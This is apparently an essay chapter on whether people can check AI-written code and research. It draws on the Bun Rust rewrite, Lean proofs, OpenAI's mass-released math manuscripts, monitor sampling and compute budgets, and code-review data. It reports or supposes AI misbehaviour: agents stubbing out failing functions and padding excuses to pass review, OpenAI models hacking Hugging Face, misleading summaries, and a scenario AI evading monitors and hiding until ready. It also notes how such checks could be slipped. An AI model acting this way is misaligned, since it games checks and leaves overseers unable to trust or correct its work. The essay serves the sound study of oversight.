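The change added just over a million lines. At two seconds a line, Sumner would have needed 70 working days to read it, so he relied mostly on automatic checks. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects code with certain memory-handling mistakes, a kind that had caused many of Bun's crashes. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds, which the agents then fixed. Bun also had a large suite of tests, which run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. Its developers had written them in a third language, so they also worked on the new version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner adopted the new code only after every test had passed on every platform, and he personally confirmed that the tests were running.

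Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner thinks that an AI author, like a human one, is biased towards getting its code accepted, so he never let the same copy both write and review a change. One reviewer noticed that some code would free the same piece of memory twice, although the code looked plausible and the compiler had accepted it.

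Sumner read the guide that told the agents how to translate each pattern, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. When he asked the agents to make every part compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders and began to add suspiciously long comments justifying their workarounds. He probably noticed this because he spent most of the 11 days reading their output as it came in. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

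The checks still missed some faults that the translation had introduced. By July, Sumner knew of 19, all of which his team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, so a reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen almost identical lines. An easier one to spot came from an agent that set a number too low, which cut the filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The agent had left a comment calling the number a stand-in, but nobody replaced it, and real projects hit the limit. A person who read that line would have caught the fault, but so would a program that searched the code for the word "stand-in".

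Nineteen known faults in about 780,000 lines is a good result if few others remain undiscovered. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has used the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy on his computer.

But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program supplies the right answers. Bun's users also complain when it crashes, so Sumner hears about many faults his tests miss. OpenBrain's researchers want new results, so nobody can write down the right answers in advance, and a flaw in a new model's goals may not cause a crash that reveals it.

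### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians have a stricter check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. A reader who trusts the program can accept the proof without trusting the author or following the argument.

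People used to do this translation slowly, by hand. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians worked eight hours a day for five days to finish one formal proof, though the pieces they add to Lean's shared library make later proofs quicker. By August 2026, an AI system could do the translation itself. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. According to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model that found the arguments also translated each of them into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files never used "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can therefore skip most of the 249-page manuscript, but still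 has to read the statements in Lean and the definitions they use.

Those statements need careful reading, because Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system writes this in Lean but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The theorem is now trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept the proof under the heading "Goldbach's conjecture". A mathematician would see the mistake at once, but only by reading the definition. The organisers of Lean's leaderboard for AI systems therefore review each new problem carefully before they add it, and leave software to verify the solutions.

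A formal proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof did not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

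Most claims in AI research are not theorems, so a proof checker can verify few of them. Researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether a new mix of training data makes a model better at mathematics. Lean could confirm that the scoring program adds up the marks correctly, but the total would still include marks for 60 questions that the model had already seen. Lean also could not confirm that Agent-4 is loyal, because nobody knows how to state that as a theorem.

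### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released far more mathematics than it had in August. It claimed progress on 372 problems, in subjects from geometry to computer science, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI reported that the average result took roughly three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, and promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

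Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The other 216 or so rested on ordinary written arguments. When OpenAI submitted proofs to a mathematics challenge in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such work "is hard to establish without expert review".

Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that the error made invalid. Lean would have rejected a proof with that mistake. The company also repaired 14 other manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts. He thought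 OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The number of attempts matters for the unverified proofs. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it failed on about nine in ten. Suppose that on 1 per cent of those failures it produced a convincing but wrong proof, and that OpenAI's own checks let it through. About 36 of the 372 claimed results would then be wrong, or nearly one in ten, even though such errors are rare. A proof that Lean has verified remains valid however many other problems the model failed to solve. An impressive experimental result, by contrast, is weaker evidence once the reader learns that 19 other experiments showed nothing.

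Mathematicians could probably review the 216 results without a Lean proof if they wanted to. If each result took a specialist two weeks, the job would take 432 weeks of work, or three weeks for 144 people. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising how OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. But only a few people have the expertise to judge any particular proof, and they have their own research to do. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

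Poor writing makes checking harder. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. As a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious. He is concerned about the results that Lean has not verified.

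The verified results also needed some human attention. Leech and colleagues reported that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming the match should take much less time than checking the proofs, since the statements are short. However, several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If they are right, those problems may have no earlier human statement to compare with the Lean version.

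OpenAI did not rubber-stamp the manuscripts, because it did not claim that anyone had checked the whole collection. It described them as raw research data and warned that the unverified ones might contain errors. In effect, it left the reviewing to mathematicians who had not agreed to do it. OpenBrain cannot pass its research to outsiders while it keeps Agent-3 secret, so it has to find the faults itself or they will carry over into its next model.

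### Looking for ten bad changes in a million

A company that cannot read every change to its code can read a random sample, but a small sample will probably miss harmful changes if they are rare. Suppose AI agents make 1,000,000 changes and ten of them are harmful. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten. She would have to read about 67,000 for an even chance, and about 259,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

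Sampling works much better on common faults. If 1 per cent of the changes share a fault, the chance that none of her 1,000 has it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Sampling is more useful for AI agents than for human staff, because thousands of copies of one model have had the same training and probably share the same faults. A small sample would quickly reveal Agent-3's p-hacking, but it would almost certainly miss a system that behaved well except on the few occasions that mattered.

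An AI monitor can check all 1,000,000 changes, but false alarms then become the problem. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless changes and catches nine of the ten harmful ones, reviewers would have about 10,000 changes to read. About one in 1,100 of these would be harmful, compared with one in 100,000 if they read changes at random. At ten minutes each, the 200 researchers in OpenBrain's silo could review all the flagged changes in a little over a working day.

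The day's work would be dull, though, and most of the researchers would see only false alarms. After a few weeks they might well start dismissing alarms without looking, as the companies in *AI 2027* do with their early lie detectors. A second monitor could help by examining only what the first had flagged. If it made its mistakes independently and also had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, only about 100 harmless changes would reach people. However, two monitors with similar training would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real number would probably be much higher. The second monitor might also dismiss some of the harmful changes that the first had caught.

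The company also has to verify that its monitor catches nine in ten harmful changes. It can plant some and count how many the monitor flags, but its staff can plant only the kinds they have thought of. The monitor could catch 90 per cent of those and none of the kind that Agent-4 would choose.

### What 1 per cent of the computing power can monitor

In *AI 2027*, monitors have a limited budget. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate in a note that if OpenBrain spends 1 per cent of its computing power on monitoring, and its monitor costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, then it can monitor a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes. A forward pass is one run of a model's calculation, which in today's language models produces roughly one word. The sum depends on how much computing power goes on running the agents:

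share monitored = monitoring budget ÷ (relative cost of the monitor × share of computing power spent running the agents)

The estimate that OpenBrain could monitor a tenth of forward passes is right only if running the agents takes all of its computing power. But in another note, about Agent-3, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that running 200,000 copies takes 6 per cent. If monitoring a forward pass takes a tenth as much computing power as running it, monitoring every one would take 0.6 per cent, which is within the 1 per cent budget. The budget would fall short only if running the agents took more than 10 per cent.

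The two notes may still be consistent. The 6 per cent figure is for March, and OpenBrain may devote a larger share to running Agent-4 in September. Training and experiments also involve huge numbers of forward passes, and if the monitors have to cover those too, a tenth could be about right. But OpenBrain could probably monitor all or nearly all of the agents' day-to-day research.

Monitoring becomes harder when the agents need less computing power than their monitors, as Agent-5 does. Suppose Agent-3 needs 50 per cent more computing power to run than Agent-5, and running Agent-5 takes 6 per cent of OpenBrain's total. Devoting 1 per cent of the total to monitoring would then cover only 11 per cent of Agent-5's forward passes, and covering them all would take 9 per cent. OpenBrain could in principle use its latest techniques to build a cleverer Agent-3 that needs less computing power. Kokotajlo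 and Lifland explain that Agent-3 does not understand the techniques well enough to do this itself, and that asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to do it would defeat the purpose.

A company that was worried enough could pay even at 9 per cent, but money would help less with Agent-4's neuralese, which Agent-3 cannot read. A monitor that checks every forward pass without understanding any of them can detect only crude signs, such as unusual patterns of activity. The scenario's coverage of only a tenth therefore probably matters less than it seems, because full coverage would give Agent-3 much more evidence that it cannot interpret.

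### When the checker is weaker than the author

A monitor can sometimes check work that it could not have produced, just as a person who could not factorise 8,633 can still check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. When the work has no such simple check, nobody may be able to tell whether the monitor is right. The Information Age article describes asking an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the most prominent results in the October release. The model called the result "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a complete expert audit. It may have found a real error, or it may have been unable to follow the argument. An expert or a Lean proof could settle the question, but a reader with either would not have needed to ask the older model.

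Scalable oversight is meant to keep this gap small by working in steps. People check Agent-2, then use it to help check Agent-3, which in turn helps them check Agent-4. But errors accumulate. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the steps fail independently, a chain of three steps works 73 per cent of the time and a chain of ten works 35 per cent of the time. Smaller steps should each be more reliable, but they take time, and OpenBrain goes from Agent-4 to Agent-5 in about two months. The steps are also unlikely to fail independently, since a flaw people miss in Agent-3 could affect every check Agent-3 later helps with.

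Work that runs correctly can still be bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from unpublished AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who had already worked on the same questions, rejected both results. Two cases don't show how often this happens. But these reviewers were about as well prepared as reviewers can be, and a company that uses agents to explore new questions will seldom have anyone like that.

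People and monitors can judge research more easily if they can read the reasoning behind it. But in September 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. This suggests that companies cannot count on newer models being as easy to monitor as older ones, so they need to retest their monitoring methods on each new model. It does not necessarily mean that the model is hiding anything or using something like neuralese.

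### Checking the agents' own accounts

Leaving most of the reading to monitors also requires accurate summaries, and what happened in 2026 gives some reason for concern. The Lean code did not match the Navier–Stokes paper, but someone who read only the paper had no obvious reason to suspect this. In the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues object that the company called these compressed summaries "reasoning traces", which suggests a fuller record than readers received.

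The agents on the Bun project also described their work in comments. Some comments were honest and useful, such as the one in which an agent called a number a stand-in, but nobody acted on it. Others explained at length why a bad workaround was acceptable. Sumner's rule against paragraph-long justifications worked because he treated any long excuse as evidence against the code. The rule doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and an agent that had learned to write short excuses would get past it.

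Ordinary journalism also contains errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports about 1,600 compiler errors on the project, while Sumner reports 16,000. Readers can compare the two accounts because Sumner published his own. At OpenBrain, somebody would have to read the agents' logs to make the same kind of comparison.

Checking a few summaries might be enough to find out whether they are generally reliable. Suppose that 5 per cent of them leave out something serious, as the report on training data did. If reviewers pick 60 summaries at random and check the work behind each one, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad summary. At three days each, the checks would take 180 days of work, which the silo's 200 researchers could finish in a day. The reviewers could then keep the monitors that write accurate summaries and retrain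 or replace the others.

The reviewers would need enough expertise to recognise a serious omission, and recognising one gets harder as the agents improve. A system could also mislead them while writing honest summaries of nearly everything. If it lied in only one summary in 10,000, a sample of 60 would include the false one about 0.6 per cent of the time.

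## Whether companies slow down or approve work unread

A company whose reviewers fall behind can let work wait rather than approve it unread. Its research would then advance only as fast as people could check the results, so running more AI agents would help little until the company found a faster way to check.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, supports this expectation. It argues more broadly that companies will keep control of their AI systems because failures are costly. A bank that let an AI agent approve bad loans, for instance, would lose the money, so it has a reason to check the loans even if no regulator asks it to.

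A company has the strongest reason to check work when a missed mistake would soon hurt the company itself. The mortgage servicers that robo-signed foreclosure papers saved on staff for years before regulators acted. OpenBrain would probably check for code that crashes its computers, because a crash would cost it money that day. It has a weaker reason to look for a flaw in Agent-4's goals, because such a flaw might cost the company nothing for years and would then hurt everyone.

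Waiting also gives a rival time to catch up. In the scenario, the main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is two months behind. Suppose OpenBrain and DeepCent could progress equally fast, but DeepCent checks nothing. If OpenBrain spends two days checking each day's output before building on it, it progresses at a third of DeepCent's speed and loses its two-month lead in three months. Under the same assumptions, a real company with a two-week lead would lose it in three weeks. If DeepCent checked its work just as carefully, OpenBrain would stay ahead, so each company's willingness to wait depends partly on what it believes about the other's reviews.

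*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It warns the West against slowing its defensive work while adversaries speed up their offensive work. An executive who believed this could agree that failures are damaging and still think that waiting would be worse.

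Both sides have plausible arguments, so what companies have done is useful evidence. Since 2025, ordinary software companies have faced a milder version of the choice between slowing down and approving work unread, and one has let researchers see its records.

### One company's review queue

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally approves before it is merged into the product.

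*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Its average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues allowed for changes that affected everyone at the company in a given month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

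The company also had more active developers by then, so its total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. In lines of code, the load grew by a factor of about 2.4 because the changes were longer.

The company delayed some of the work and let some through without human approval. Its reviewers may well have approved other changes without reading them.

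Changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer took longer to merge. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from the first saved code to the merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The average change then moved faster again, which He and colleagues attribute to the work that bypassed careful human review, since the people who still did such reviews had not become quicker.

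For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. The number that reviewers commented on rose by about two-thirds, from roughly 39 to 65, though it fell as a share of the total. The number they approved without comment rose from about 50 to 145, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from about 11 to 100.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, while the number she approved without comment doubled. This fits the argument that review capacity grows slowly.

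A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The records also do not show how long reviewers spent reading, whereas the Utah courts' system recorded this for judges. But if reviewers had read twice as many changes with the same care, and found faults at the same rate, they would have commented on about twice as many. They might have found fewer faults because the AI reviewers had already caught the obvious ones. That is probably not the whole explanation, though the data cannot rule it out.

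He and colleagues also found evidence against simple rubber-stamping. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the ones AI had written drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge. When people did review AI-written code, they seem to have treated it with at least as much suspicion as a colleague's.

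The company gave its developers AI tools with no spending limit, and much of its code was new, so the gain in output and the strain on reviewers may be larger than elsewhere. But developers at other organisations describe the same strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing number of pull requests can tire reviewers and lead them to review superficially or not at all.

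The company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code. Programmers disagreed about the rule online. Some criticised the quality of code produced this way, and others thought that people should keep the final decision to merge, or should review the parts that matter most. The rule does not produce rubber-stamping, because nobody at StrongDM certifies that a person has read the code.

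### Why a steady revert rate proves little

Reverts, which undo a merged change, usually because it broke something, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of He and colleagues' study than at the start. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers regard as nearly flat. A manager could conclude from these figures that the missing human reviews had done no harm.

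The merge rate is poor evidence for that, because a company that approves changes more easily will merge the bad ones too. Reverts are better evidence, but an engineer can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault and traces it to its source. Suppose that, of 1,000 changes, ten crash the product under heavy use in ways no reviewer could have foreseen, and ten open security holes that nobody will discover for a year. Engineers revert the ten that crash the product. A careful reviewer would have stopped six of the security holes before the merge. If she stops reading, all ten reach the product instead of four, but the revert rate stays at about 1 per cent.

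Other figures from the company are just as hard to interpret. Developers who used AI as heavily as was typical in April 2026 opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They may have been fixing old bugs they had never had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers had no records that would settle the question.

He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. The developers opened a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were probably busier overall. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out damage that takes longer to appear.

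The lost reviews may also have caught fewer problems than one would expect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review by its model, Claude, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai, before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers had let all of those bugs through. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the result does not show how many false alarms Claude would have raised or how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss.

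For OpenBrain, the faults that matter most are those that cause no visible failure. Suppose it adopts a mix of training data that raised a test score only because the test questions had leaked into the data. Nothing would crash and nobody would see a reason to undo the change, so OpenBrain's revert rate would stay low despite the fault.

### More code, but not many more releases

Merged code does not always reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the coding activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It counts commits, the small batches of changes that programmers save. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

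Much less of this reached the public. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started 50 per cent more projects but made only 30 per cent more releases than developers without AI. Someone who used to make 100 commits and ten releases would now make 280 commits and 13 releases, or about 22 commits per release instead of ten.

Demirer and colleagues think that human bottlenecks explain the gap. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this low means that extra AI effort is worth little without extra human effort to go with it. A simple formula with that elasticity, which gives the two kinds of effort equal weight, shows how strong the limit is:

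output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises to 2.8, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort could not raise output by more than 26 per cent unless people also did more. The example assumes equal weights, so the result's closeness to the study's 30 per cent is partly luck.

If agents write far more code than people can deal with and the rest waits, the gap supports the view that review limits how fast code is released. But people also decide what is worth building, test it and persuade somebody to use it before release, and the study does not show whether review or one of these other steps held the developers back.

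A less flattering reading is that most of the extra code was not worth releasing. Agents make it quick to try an idea and abandon it, and if a programmer discards nine experiments out of ten, review did not hold up those nine. Releases may also have grown, and one with twice as many commits might do twice as much for its users. There is some reason to doubt this, because Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps across four marketplaces but no rise in total usage. The new apps may have been poor, or people may have had no more time to spend on apps.

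The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a human bottleneck limits output only while the company requires the human step. Merged changes roughly doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, but someone had changed what a merge required. Anyone can remove the human step by changing a setting, and the formula then no longer applies. OpenBrain's managers would be under much more pressure to remove it than the managers of a business that sells customer-support software.

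### What AI companies report about their own work

Most figures on research inside AI companies come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, but even useless lines take time to review. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 and the amount per person has grown eightfold, she would now need her whole working day to review it at the same pace.

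Anthropic calls human code review "a new bottleneck", and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. The company says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, but gives no figure for how much of the merged code a person reads.

One of Anthropic's other measures shows how hard it would be to notice a decline in human review. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent had clearly done the job without needing corrections. Anthropic takes the falling number of corrections as a sign of better code. That is probably most of the explanation, but corrections would also fall if engineers stopped reading the code.

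Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. Under the definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all this without understanding the work.

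In about a quarter of the work, a person formally approves something that Claude mostly did alone. This is probably the closest real parallel to the rubber-stamping that readers infer from AI 2027. Anthropic's figures do not show whether the person examines the work first. It would count as Claude-led whether they read every line or glanced at a summary.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work that models drive, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as roon said that staff now had to ask one copy of OpenAI's Astra model to read what another had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. These are two people's impressions, and others at OpenAI may be more careful. The loss of will that Selsam describes is more worrying than the loss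 of ability, because having more time would not necessarily make him read the code.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described steps by which companies adopt AI. He put Anthropic on the third step and said it was "pushing toward" the fourth. At the third, people look at the agents' work only when something seems to need attention. At the fourth, Claude itself starts most of the agents. Most of the work then needs no approval, and nobody is responsible for having read it.

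In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An AI monitor checks all their actions before they take effect. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Human reviewers spending ten seconds on each decision would need to number more than 17,000, all working full time. No company would hire that many people to do this, and this kind of checking suits a machine anyway.

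Another system reviews the agents' actions afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. That is ten per working day, few enough for a small team to read properly. Human reviewers see only one flagged transcript in 2,000 and depend on automated review to pick out the right one. The system looks for threats and bad behaviour, not for experiments that tested the wrong thing, so it could miss an honest mistake in a research result.

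OpenAI published comparable measures in September 2026, including how often its agents needed human intervention on tasks of different lengths. A high rate would offer some reassurance that people were still involved. Bodkin and colleagues object that the measure does not distinguish a researcher who understood the code from one who saw that the output looked wrong and told the agent to try again.

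They also looked at leading open-source AI projects, whose public records let anyone check the evidence without relying on a company's description of itself. The projects were producing more code, and people were writing fewer review comments per line. The rate was much lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. But comments per line would also fall if AI-written code were longer, and He and colleagues found slightly more comments on AI-written changes after adjusting for size.

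Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce anything that experts could not understand. The evidence from 2026 fits their prediction that volume will overwhelm oversight. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers likewise run short of time in the spring of 2027, months before they can no longer understand Agent-4's work.

### When a company did stop

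Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause delayed OpenAI's work while it had close competitors. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better than a simple account in which companies keep racing whatever happens.

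However, OpenAI paused because of an incident, not because its staff had fallen behind on their reading. Closer review might have prevented the attack, but a backlog of unread work would not have made the news or angered another company, because it builds up gradually, usually seems fine, and has no clear victim.

A company that stops after visible incidents will learn about AI systems that are careless or clumsy. Agent-4 is neither, and it would avoid causing an incident before it was ready. In the race ending, the company's leaders get warning signs from their own researchers, but no outside victim forces them to act on them.

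A company that wanted to produce work no faster than people could review it would have to decide how much unreviewed work to allow. It might, for example, commit to running fewer agents if people have read less than half of the changes to its training code. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level of its published measures at which it would limit the work. Most of the conditions for a pause that companies and researchers have proposed concern a model's capabilities or evidence that it is misaligned.

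Anthropic says that slowing down would probably be good if it gave society more time, and it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it would be reluctant to stop alone, because it thinks a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee hears much the same argument about DeepCent. The argument is reasonable, and a company can use it to justify continuing for as long as it has a rival.

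In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought companies would pace themselves safely, while President Trump rejected new rules. None of them gave staff being unable to read what the agents had written as a reason to slow down.

METR has since published an outside assessment of the pace of AI development at Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei made his appeal while METR was still doing the assessment, and the finding mostly covers the months before the appeal, so it does not show that Anthropic ignored its own advice.

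The estimate is also uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. He considers this several months ahead of AI 2027, although the scenario's forecasters had judged progress in 2025 well behind the scenario.

Anthropic would struggle to double its speed without many more reviewers if people still had to examine everything as thoroughly as before. It may have hired more reviewers, AI reviewers may have made the human ones quicker, or people may be checking less. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi, but Anthropic had METR's analysis of the bottlenecks removed from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the details were commercially sensitive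 and could help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. They also leave outsiders unable to tell how much human review still slows the company down.

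## Safeguards on human review, and whether they carry over to AI research

American laboratories may not let one person examine more than 100 cervical smears in a day. When samples arrive faster than the staff can read them, the samples wait or the laboratory finds more staff. An AI company would need a similar rule if it wanted its research to advance no faster than people could check it.

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a technician searches a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer. Most slides are normal. The Los Angeles Times article *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reports that some laboratories used to charge as little as $1 a smear to win doctors' orders for more expensive tests. That low price gave them a strong incentive to screen slides quickly.

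By late 1987 the Pap test was getting a lot of press coverage. *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (1989), in the medical journal JAMA, lists several reports, including one on the front page of the Wall Street Journal that November. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Pap Test*, a documentary about the scandal, a pathologist recalls that a few laboratories were doing "almost criminal work". Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) explains that Congress passed a law in 1988, after several women whose tests had wrongly found nothing died of cervical cancer.

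Southern California's largest Pap smear laboratory, Central Pathology, processed about 2,600 smears a day. Federal officials found 45 misdiagnoses in a random sample of 1,200 specimens, or nearly 4 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Decertifies Pap Smear Lab*. At that rate, the laboratory would have produced about 100 wrong results a day, including both false alarms and missed cancers. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Shutdown Causes Backlog in Processing Pap Smear Tests* gives an alleged error rate of 21 per cent, but the random sample is probably the better guide to the laboratory's ordinary work. When the state closed the laboratory, its customers overwhelmed other laboratories, at least one of which had to turn doctors away.

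### The limit on slides

The limit of 100 slides is a maximum, and laboratories must not treat it as a target. Under the rule, quoted in Roberson's (2012) comment to a federal advisory committee, a supervisor sets each technician's limit based on performance and reassesses it at least every six months. One hundred slides in an eight-hour day allow 4 minutes 48 seconds each. New York is stricter. The August 2026 proposals from the state's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), would allow 80 smears in no less than eight hours, or six minutes each.

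Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10 per cent of the slides that a technician has passed as normal. Suppose she misses 30 abnormal slides in a year, and a colleague re-examines a random tenth of her work and recognises every miss. On average, 27 of the 30 women still get the wrong result. But there is a 96 per cent chance that the colleague will find at least one miss, so the laboratory will probably learn about the problem. Utah's judges get no such feedback on the warrants they approve.

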